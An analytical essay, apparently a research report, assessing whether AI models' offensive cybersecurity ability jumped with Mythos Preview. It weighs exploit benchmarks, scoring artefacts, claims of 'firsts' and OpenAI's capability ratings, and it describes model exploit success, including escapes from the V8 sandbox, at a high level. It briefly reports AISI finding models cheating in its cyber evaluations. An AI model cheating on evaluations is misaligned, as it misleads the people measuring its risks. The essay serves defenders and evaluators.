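Other groups have found similar rates of progress. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research that involved ten security professionals. Lyptus put the doubling time at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens per task, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours.

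The token budget has a large effect on a model's measured time horizon. According to AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, when Lyptus reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed with a budget of ten million tokens, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That increase equals ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus estimates, without any change to the model. AISI also reports that raising the limit on computation changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

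Taking the horizon from one study and the trend from another is also unsafe. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports a June 2025 estimate that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, with a doubling time of about five months. Going from six minutes to Lyptus's three hours by February 2026 would put Opus 4.6 about 16 months ahead of that trend. Much of this apparent jump probably comes from differences between the tests, since Peters used other tasks and single-shot evaluations.

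### Epoch AI's index of security benchmarks

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into an index called the Cyber-ECI. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can place two models on one scale even if they took different tests. A harder benchmark can also replace an old one on which the best models have nearly full marks, provided that some models have taken both.

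Scores on the index had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025. A model's lead in months is its distance above that line divided by the line's monthly rise. If the line rose by two points a month, a model 14 points above it would be seven months ahead.

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Both models were therefore probably above the trend, but the intervals overlap, so the index alone leaves some doubt about which had the larger lead. The uncertainty in Mythos Preview's lead matters to defenders because seven months is longer than Anthropic's 135-day disclosure limit, while the low end of the interval is shorter.

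Epoch AI says that much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-bench. SCONE-bench is Anthropic's own test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Anthropic itself ran the model on every test except AISI's ranges.

Mythos Preview's SCONE-bench score may also not be comparable with other models' scores. Epoch AI describes a benchmark of 405 contracts, but it bases Mythos Preview's score of 100% on Anthropic's remark that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. In that remark, Cheng and colleagues were describing a newer set of only 12. The other models' scores may come from the full set.

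The Cyber-ECI is a specialised version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers general AI ability. A similar lead on both would suggest a general advance that also improved the model's security work. A lead on the security index alone would point to a narrower cause, such as more training on security problems, or tasks that reward a model only once it passes a certain level of skill. That lead would matter just as much to people defending software, but it would be weak evidence that overall AI progress had sped up.

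If Mythos Preview's exploit skills came from general improvements, as Anthropic says, the model should also be strong on ordinary software work. AISI offers a rough check using results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering. Since late 2024, these time horizons have doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview in the data and every 4 months with it. This suggests the model was somewhat above the software trend, but doesn't indicate a dramatic general jump.

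### What the exploit tests measured

The Firefox test used flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the programs in web pages. Besides the 181 working exploits, Mythos Preview gained partial control in another 29 attempts. The count covers successful attempts, so many of them may have used the same flaw. The model attacked the engine in isolation, which is much easier than taking over a complete browser. Anthropic ran this test itself and compared Mythos Preview only with Opus 4.6.

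In another of Anthropic's internal tests, models also have to find the vulnerabilities themselves. Each model is run once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects. The worst crash it produces is graded from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a little more than twice as many as either older model. It also produced a handful at tiers 3 and 4 and ten at tier 5, which neither older model reached.

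Outside researchers designed the next two tests. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, and left V8's standard defences on. Each model received the patch for a flaw and had 300 turns to exploit the flaw. A turn was one round of thinking and one action. The researchers counted the best of three attempts.

Mythos Preview ran code of its choice using 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models did this with any flaw under the same conditions, although GPT-5.5 succeeded with one when it used OpenAI's own scaffold. Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the transcripts to the benchmark's researchers, who verified the results.

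Mythos Preview's attempts cost an average of $204 each, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5. Three attempts at each of the 41 flaws would come to about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Google offers about seven times that amount, $10,000, to the first person who submits a working exploit for such a flaw.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of software. It uses 898 known flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit, with the main defences off. It then has to retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. An AI judge checks whether the model used the intended flaw. The researchers later repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

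| Model | Intended flaw exploited | Of these, in the Linux kernel | Secret retrieved by any flaw | Intended flaw, defences on | Developer ran the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 12 | 226 | 45 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 22 | 210 | 21 | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 1 | 65 | 3 | No |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1 | 36 | 0 | Yes |

Mythos Preview succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.6, but only three times as often as GPT-5.4. Anthropic's comparison with Opus 4.6 therefore makes the advance look larger than it was for the field as a whole. The lead over GPT-5.4's successor, GPT-5.5, was about 30%, or 8% if any flaw counts. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, which Wang and colleagues consider an especially important sign of skill. But with the defences on, which is closer to a real attack, Mythos Preview succeeded more than twice as often as GPT-5.5.

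Small differences in procedure may have helped Mythos Preview. Wang and colleagues say that it received an additional file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical for all models. Anthropic's runs had only one AI judge, based on Claude, while the other runs had two. People checked 58 exploits and found that the Claude judge had wrongly accepted two that used a different flaw. At that error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, which is far too few to remove its lead.

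The two-hour limit probably lowered Mythos Preview's score. In a test that allowed six hours per flaw, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours.

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks that test a different skill, carrying out a multi-step attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one called "The Last Ones", a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and faces no active defenders.

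AISI ran these tests, while Anthropic tested its own model in the rest of the five. Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in four, so this is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better. Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before.

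### How a test can give a false jump

A benchmark is saturated when its scores are too near the maximum to separate models. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, Mythos 5 (Mythos Preview's successor) scored 83.8%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version of GPT-5.5, scored 85.6%. Epoch AI suspects that unclear instructions make much higher scores impossible. A range this narrow could easily hide a real jump, which may be one reason some people thought GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equally good.

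A benchmark that replaces a saturated one may be too new to establish a trend. ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out in May 2026, after Mythos Preview, and their published comparisons cover only recent models. They show a wide gap between those models, but neither has enough history to show a trend. A new test also can't show how quickly weaker models had been improving if they all score close to zero on it. The Cyber-ECI is useful despite its flaws because it connects the new tests to older ones.

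Memorised answers can also raise a score. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, and so are explanations of how to exploit some of them. The grader randomises memory addresses and repeats each test, so a model can't pass by copying an address from an old exploit. In the main runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, and none received credit. But a model could still use a general method it had memorised, and the researchers don't claim to have ruled this out.

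Flaws found after a model's training are better evidence. Cheng and colleagues say the latest training cutoff among the models they tested was 1 January 2026. Opus 4.6 found the Firefox flaws after that date, so Mythos Preview is unlikely to have memorised exploits for them. The 12 smart contracts in the new SCONE-bench also come from attacks reported after the cutoff. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12, with eight attempts at each, and took funds worth $35 million.

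That sum was about 75% more than the next-best model took. Cheng and colleagues report that the amount taken by Anthropic's recent models has been doubling every 0.7 months. At that rate, 75% is less than three weeks of progress, so by this measure Mythos Preview hardly looks like a jump. But with only 12 contracts, one or two valuable ones can largely decide the total, so it is an unreliable basis for any trend.

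A single model name can also cover several checkpoints, the versions a developer saves during training. Some evaluators tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI found very close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners in April was much stronger. AISI has published results for two versions, and only the newer one completed both cyber ranges. People who disagree about whether Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 may therefore be relying on results from different versions.

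Scores also depend on whether a model attempts a task and keeps trying. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was impossible to exploit. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons, even with OpenAI's external filters off. A later model that is merely more persistent or less likely to refuse can score much higher without being much more skilled.

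Cheating can have the same effect. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators need to read the transcripts as well as the scores, especially when a new model does unexpectedly well.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Researchers had already argued over a similar problem with language models in general. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collected tasks, including some in arithmetic, on which models performed at about chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. If that pattern is real, earlier scores could give little warning of a new ability.

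Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. The answer to a multi-digit sum, for example, usually counts as wrong if a single digit is wrong. When they gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right, scores rose smoothly with model size. In one large collection of tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also created apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing similarly harsh rules.

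Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that requiring an exact answer can hide gradual progress, but pointed out that scores also rise sharply on many classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right. So Schaeffer and colleagues' reply doesn't rule out every sudden improvement, but it is a good reason to look for partial scores before concluding that one has happened.

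The problem is worse in a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each step has the same independent chance of success, and the attempt ends at the first failure.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average number of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 97% | 38% | 20.1 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

Raising the chance of success at each step from 90% to 97% makes the complete attack 11 times as likely, but only a little more than doubles the average number of steps completed. On the same assumptions, GPT-5.5's three completions in ten on "The Last Ones" correspond to a 96.3% chance at each step, and Mythos Preview's six in ten to 98.4%. These percentages are only illustrative, because some steps are much harder than others and an agent can often try again. AISI also publishes the average number of steps completed, which gives a fairer view of progress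 between models.

ExploitBench gives partial credit, so Mythos Preview can be compared with public models at each stage of an exploit. It caused a crash or similar evidence of the flaw in 37 of the 41 cases, compared with 27 for GPT-5.5, the best public model at this stage. It gained some control inside V8's sandbox in 35 cases, compared with 16 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mythos Preview gained access beyond the sandbox in 21 cases and could run any code in 18, compared with 2 and 0 for GPT-5.5. The relative gap starts modest and grows at each stage, as it would if many smaller advantages were adding up.

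The models differ most in how often they escape the sandbox. Mythos Preview escaped in 21 of the 35 cases in which it had gained some control inside, while the public models together escaped in 2 of 54. Partial credit therefore makes the overall jump look less sudden but doesn't remove it. Escaping the sandbox may itself involve many small steps that the benchmark doesn't score, so earlier models may have been improving at this stage without it showing in their scores.

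A sudden rise in complete exploits is dangerous for defenders even if the underlying skill rose smoothly. But partial scores give them earlier warning. Someone who saw models regularly gaining control inside the sandbox would have had reason to expect escapes before the first one occurred.

### Whether the jump continued

Later models' scores should help show whether a jump was a one-off or part of a lasting change in the rate of improvement, in which the lead over the old trend keeps growing. Results from June to September 2026 provide some evidence for each.

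Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and described it as only modestly better at security work than Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's account of the scores supports that description. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios from the security firm Irregular, Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, it triggered a crash 80% of the time, compared with 76.7% for Mythos Preview. Gains of this size might be ordinary progress over two months.

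OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, claims that this model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as many output tokens. GPT-5.5 had been roughly four months behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's scale, and by its own account OpenAI closed the gap on ExploitBench in about two months. But the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates is wide enough to explain the difference between four months and two. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to produce a complete exploit for Chromium or Firefox without help.

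In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's next model scored 100% on ExploitBench. The benchmark had gone from a difficult new test to a saturated one in under four months. The security vendor Penligent, repeating OpenAI's figures, puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 78.5%, and LLM Stats lists a self-reported 78% for Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model.

However, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored only 39% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, so progress may be slower than it sounds. Memorization of the older flaws could explain part of the drop. The choice of flaws could also explain part of it, because the original set contains flaws already known or strongly suspected to be exploitable, and the new set may include harder ones. Testing older models on the new set would help to tell these explanations apart.

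ExploitGym isn't saturated, and noze gives Astra's score there as 42.4%. Mythos Preview's 157 successes come to 17.5%, but the two figures aren't comparable because scores depend on the test set-up, which almost doubled the result for GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 succeeded with 13.4% of the flaws, whereas OpenAI's own figure, as reported by Neowin, is 25.95%. OpenAI also says it tested the GPT-5.6 models through a faster service than the public one, which lets a model do more work before the time limit.

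Comparing OpenAI's figures with each other is safer, though those may also come from different set-ups. Astra's score is about 1.6 times that of GPT-5.5, which was released less than five months earlier. But GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI first previewed in May, had already scored 39.5%. Astra scored only three percentage points higher, so most of the apparent gain came from specialised work on an existing model.

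*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, describes a "sharp increase" in cyber capability. Astra scored 100% on individual vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for Sol. Both tests are now too easy to show how much better Astra is. Astra scored 52% for evading detection, barely above Sol's 51%, and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

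A one-off jump by a single company looks unlikely, because two companies were above the trend in the same month and OpenAI claimed better results by September. The trend may have sped up before Mythos Preview, since AISI had already cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. But Mythos 5's small improvement and Astra's narrow lead over GPT-5.5-Cyber fit a jump followed by ordinary progress better. A faster trend is the slightly better explanation overall, but Epoch AI's index predates GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, and we can't tell from scores from such different set-ups whether the lead has kept growing. A much better test would be to run every model from Opus 4.6 to Astra on the rebuilt ExploitBench, with the same scaffold and number of turns.

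## Deciding whether a capability is new

Benchmark scores show how much better Mythos Preview was than its predecessors at things they could all do to some extent. Anthropic also reported results that sound like firsts. The model found flaws that had survived for decades, wrote complete exploits for well-defended systems, and did this even for staff with no security training. Often nobody has an earlier score to compare with such a result, so a reader has to ask other questions about it:

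- Had any earlier system done it at all, under comparable conditions?
- Does the system succeed regularly, or did it succeed once in many attempts?
- Could the answer have been in its training data?
- What did people contribute, from choosing the target to finishing the exploit?
- Does the ability carry over to other targets?
- Do experts with no stake in the product call the result new in kind?

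A result can fail one of these tests and still be important. For example, a model might write an exploit of a kind that human experts write every month. No expert would call that exploit new in kind, but it may be the first of its kind that a machine has written without help.

### How each word narrows a "first"

Big Sleep's 2024 discovery of a flaw in SQLite shows how much a claim to be first can depend on its wording. The agent found the flaw by starting from a past change to the code. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* describes how another AI system, the team's Atlantis, had found a real flaw in the same program two months earlier. It did so during the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal, although the team hadn't known that SQLite would be one of the targets. The flaw Atlantis found makes SQLite crash when a user names a certain search setting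 but gives no value for it. A notice at Openwall (2024), dated 16 August, mentioned the find and said that SQLite's developers had fixed the flaw.

Google Project Zero credited Team Atlanta in its own announcement and still claimed a first. Every qualifier in the claim excludes something.

| Qualifier | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "public" | Anything a company or government found and kept secret |
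| "AI agent" | Fuzzers, including those with drivers written by a language model |
| "previously unknown" | Planted flaws and old flaws used as tests |
| "exploitable" | Flaws that only crash the program |
| "memory-safety" | Logic flaws, such as a login page that admits the wrong people |
| "widely used real-world software" | Contest programs and obscure projects |

The word "exploitable" excludes Team Atlanta's bug. Mark Brand of the Big Sleep team explained in IT Brew's *Google's Big Sleep AI agent finds a zero day* (2024) that attackers can't usually use a flaw like the one Atlantis found to take control of a system. Team Atlanta also concedes that human researchers might consider the bug trivial.

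However, the Big Sleep team didn't publish an exploit either. Their agent ran a version of SQLite with extra internal checks, one of which stopped the program. The human researchers worked out that an ordinary version would corrupt a pointer, a value that holds a memory address. They called this "likely exploitable" and said that the details varied with the compiler. So the distinction between the two finds rests on an expert prediction that this bug is exploitable, though the prediction is a reasonable one.

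Big Sleep's claim may well be true, but it is narrow. Without the word "exploitable", it would be false, because Team Atlanta's system was two months earlier. It would also be false without "AI agent", because AFL was finding many bugs in SQLite years earlier, in 2015. The Big Sleep team itself called its results minor compared with the "dramatic step-change" that AFL had brought. That November, Google (2024) made a claim that is harder to refute, calling its OpenSSL flaw "one of the first" that language models had discovered in critical software. However, a conventional fuzzer had found the crash, using a driver the model wrote.

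Big Sleep's result is less likely to come from training data, because the flaw was in code that SQLite had not yet released and nobody had reported it. But one published success, from a starting point that people supplied, can't establish that the agent would work on other programs.

### What the age of a flaw measures

The best-known examples from the Mythos Preview announcement are a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for many large services. A flaw can remain undiscovered for years because it is hard to find or because nobody examined the code, so its age alone is not a reliable measure of difficulty.

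A flaw's age alone doesn't show whether it was hard to find or whether few people looked for it. If a careful reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that it survives ten independent reviews is about one in a thousand, but it can last for 27 years if nobody reviews the code. A flaw that a reviewer has only a 2% chance of noticing will survive ten reviews about 82% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many competent people or tools examined the relevant code, and Anthropic doesn't give that number for OpenBSD.

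A third flaw from the same announcement shows why a flaw's age is poor evidence that it was hard to find. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the network file-sharing code of FreeBSD, another operating system. The code allowed up to 400 bytes of a stranger's data into a space with room for 96. This is the same mistake as in the picture viewer from the first section, and Carlini and colleagues call it relatively straightforward. They sensibly conclude that a model can search even the files people skip because they assume someone has already checked them.

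The OpenBSD flaw does seem difficult to find, judging by the code. When computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver can report which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD failed to check one end of the range in such a report. That omission is normally harmless, because a crash would require one number to be both below one limit and above a higher one. But OpenBSD's method of comparing numbers gave wrong answers when they were about two billion apart, so a number could appear to meet both conditions. An attacker could use this to crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over the network. To find the flaw, a reader has to notice the missing check, work out what would happen in a case that looks impossible, and realise that the case can occur.

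The FFmpeg flaw had survived years of extensive fuzzing, which is good evidence that fuzzers were bad at finding it but weak evidence that it was hard to find by reading the code. The flaw appears only when a single video frame contains 65,536 slices, while ordinary video uses a handful. A coverage-guided fuzzer probably gets no sign that it is getting closer as the number of slices rises. Someone reading the code, however, might notice that one counter can grow too large for the space where another part of the program stores it. The flaw's age also depends on how one counts, because the underlying mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only when programmers reorganised the code in 2010.

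Neither flaw gave Anthropic a way to take over a machine. The OpenBSD flaw causes a crash, and Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be difficult to turn into a working exploit.

Finding flaws this old is not new either. AISLE's system had already found flaws in OpenSSL dating from 1998, the same year that OpenBSD added the faulty code in Anthropic's example. Anthropic also chose that example because it was the oldest of the thousands of flaws its model had found so far. The oldest flaw in a collection that large will often be very old, even if the typical one is not.

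The number of attempts and their cost are more useful. Anthropic ran its scaffold on OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000 and found several dozen other flaws. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000, and found several other important flaws. These figures are good evidence that the discoveries weren't a fluke, but they can't show that an earlier model would have failed, because Anthropic didn't publish a matching search by Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues say that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, and AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

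Results from curl, the data-transfer library, also suggest that previous effort matters. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Someone with access to Mythos then scanned the project's 178,000 lines for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. If old flaws survived mainly because they were too hard for earlier AI tools to find, a much stronger model should have found more of them in curl. But curl may have had few serious flaws left for any tool to find.

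### Complete exploits against defended systems

The exploits are better evidence of a new capability. Before April 2026, the best public result from a language model working alone on a browser was Opus 4.6's two crude exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD flaw and wrote an exploit for it with no human help after the first request. The exploit gives a stranger on the internet complete control of the server.

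Two facts make this result less dramatic. The flaw was unusually easy to exploit, because the compiler's usual guard was missing and FreeBSD doesn't randomise where its kernel, the core of the operating system, sits in memory. An outside security company had also shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with human guidance, so the new part was exploiting it without guidance. That matters a lot in practice, because skilled people are expensive and attackers can't easily hire thousands of them.

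Anthropic has nearly a dozen examples of the model chaining two, three or four Linux flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. In a separate test, the researchers gave it 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those, which gives a success rate that a single impressive exploit can't. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

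When a model exploits a known flaw, it may be remembering a published exploit. In a few cases, Mythos Preview referred to published explanations of how to exploit the flaw it was working on. Carlini and colleagues doubt that memory explains the exploits they describe, because the model wrote equally sophisticated ones for previously unknown flaws. That is a good argument, but outsiders couldn't check it in April because most of those flaws were still secret. The hashes Anthropic published didn't help, because a hash doesn't prove anything about a document's contents, as Carlini and colleagues note.

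The announcement also includes failures. After several thousand scans, the model couldn't exploit any Linux flaw from another machine, because the kernel's layers of defence stopped it. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit. In several browsers, it found the flaws and combined them into a basic exploit by itself, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make some of the attacks more serious. In one case, this joint work produced an attack that let a web page write to the operating system's kernel when someone visited it, so the model didn't achieve that result unaided.

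Anthropic says that unnamed expert penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, thought some of these exploits would have taken them weeks. A more informative opinion comes from Seunghyun Lee, one of the two researchers behind ExploitBench, the test that uses known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Cheng and colleagues quote his comment on an exploit that Mythos Preview wrote for a flaw from 2023. Public exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time, whereas the model's worked almost every time, which matters because attackers may get only one attempt.

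Lee had privately discussed this exact approach with the person who wrote the original exploit, and says they "quickly dismissed" it as too complex. As far as he knows, nothing public describes the technique. This is strong evidence that Mythos Preview hadn't copied the answer, and that it could carry out a plan that two specialists had considered impractical.

The example is weaker evidence that the model can invent new methods. Both experts had already thought of the plan and rejected it without trying it, perhaps only because it would have taken too long. A model doesn't get bored or have to give up other work, so complexity is less of an obstacle for it. The example also comes from a close study of only a few of the model's attempts. But Lee doesn't work for Anthropic and knows the flaw well, so his opinion deserves more weight than general praise from a customer.

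The ability also wasn't confined to that example. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran code of its choice using 21 of the 41 flaws, counting runs in which the test software prompted models to keep working or to finish in time. Together, the results support a claim that it was the first publicly known AI system to write complete exploits regularly and without help for a range of defended software, but they don't show that it could break into any well-defended system.

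### Exploits for people without security training

Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find flaws that would let them run code on another machine, left it running overnight, and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. If this happens reliably, it may matter more than the old flaws or the exploits themselves, because many more people could then attack a system.

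This anecdote is also the least well documented. Anthropic doesn't say how many engineers tried this, which targets they chose, or how often they failed. Engineers at an AI company also aren't typical beginners. They can program, know how to instruct a model, and have colleagues who can set up the scaffold and check the result. Anthropic probably paid for the computing too. The anecdote shows that at least some successes didn't require formal security training, but not that a person with no technical background could do the same.

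Beginners may already have been able to find flaws with AI. Stenberg says that all modern AI models are good at finding flaws and that anyone with time and some willingness to experiment can now do it. The ability of a beginner to get a complete exploit may be new. Beginners can run the exploit to see whether it works, which removes one of the hardest parts of their job, telling a real flaw from a plausible mistake.

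A beginner also needs to know how serious a flaw is, and the model seems good at judging this. Security contractors reviewed 198 of its reports and gave the same severity rating in 89% of them and a rating within one level in 98%. The contractors worked for Anthropic and may have seen the model's rating before giving their own, which could have raised the agreement.

A small experiment would settle much of this. Researchers could recruit programmers with no security experience and randomly assign them Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 or ordinary tools. Each person would get the same targets, time and budget, and the researchers would count working exploits. Cheng and colleagues expect exploit writing to need "dramatically less specialist expertise" as models like Mythos Preview become widely available, which is plausible but so far only a prediction.

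### A new kind of flaw and a new ability to exploit old kinds

Stenberg has never seen an AI tool report a new kind of vulnerability. In his experience, AI tools find more instances of well-known mistakes. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* similarly reports that an early version of Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, but none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla also found no kind of flaw that people could find and the model couldn't.

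These observations concern whether the kinds of flaw and technique are new, which is separate from whether a model has become much better at using them. They are still sometimes taken as evidence against a leap. The first person to realise that an overlong input could take over a program discovered a new kind of flaw, and everyone who has found a buffer overflow since has found another instance of it. Anthropic claimed a leap in finding and exploiting flaws. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview used well-understood techniques, and they consider only the particular flaws and the ways the model combined them to be new.

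New kinds of flaw matter because they could endanger software that its developers had good reason to think was safe, and defences designed for known attacks might not stop them. Finding one would also be stronger evidence of original thinking than finding another flaw of a known kind, because it is harder to do just by paying for more runs. Mozilla doubts that future models will reveal flaws beyond human understanding, because people design software like Firefox in separate parts that they can reason about. It admits this could change if AI-written code becomes too complicated for people to follow.

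For most practical purposes, though, the ability to exploit known kinds of flaw matters more, because a data theft does the same harm to the victim even if the method is familiar. Carlini and colleagues point out that most human experts reuse known kinds, so nearly all of them would also fail a test that requires a new one. But a standard based on ability can be too easy to meet if somebody describes the task as narrowly as the Big Sleep team did. Anyone using this standard should therefore state who could do the task before, how often they succeeded and what it cost them.

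By that standard, the exploit results look new and the discovery results mostly don't. OpenAI's o3 found a flaw in the Linux kernel by reading its code. Almost a year later, Mozilla overstated the change when it said that computers had been "completely incapable" of finding flaws by reasoning through source code until a few months before. Epoch AI also judges that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development but that earlier models were already very good at discovery.

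### Capability thresholds

AI companies have formal ways of marking new capabilities. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and a Critical capability as one that could create unprecedented routes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

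The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the definition of High for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating either complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two capabilities, either of which can qualify a model as Critical. The first is finding and exploiting unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. The second is devising and carrying out new strategies for complete attacks on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

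| Date | Model | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | Below High |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High |
| Between November 2025 and February 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Critical not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical |

The wording of OpenAI's early ratings suggests that its models approached the High threshold gradually. The *GPT-5-Codex System Card* describes that model as stronger at security than its predecessors but still below High. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* predicts that models will cross the threshold "in the near future" if current trends continue, and the *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* calls that model "very capable" but not High.

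OpenAI's models improved greatly on a set of security challenges while their cybersecurity risk rating stayed below High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. When the rating changed in February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more definite, calling it the first model that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026). Dating a jump by the ratings would miss the rise from 27% to 76% and place the jump three months later, when OpenAI made a precautionary decision.

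The ratings also don't measure how far apart the levels are. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out almost five months after GPT-5.3-Codex, was still High, so the ratings don't reflect any of the progress between those two models. Nearly seven months passed between the first High rating and the first Critical one, but nobody can say whether that was fast without knowing the distance between the levels.

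A company rates only its own models, so an ability may exist before any model is rated for it. In April, Anthropic said Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and had written many of the exploits without human help. That sounds close to OpenAI's first condition for Critical, almost five months before Astra received the rating. But OpenAI didn't rate Mythos Preview, and the model's failure to exploit Linux from another machine might have counted against it.

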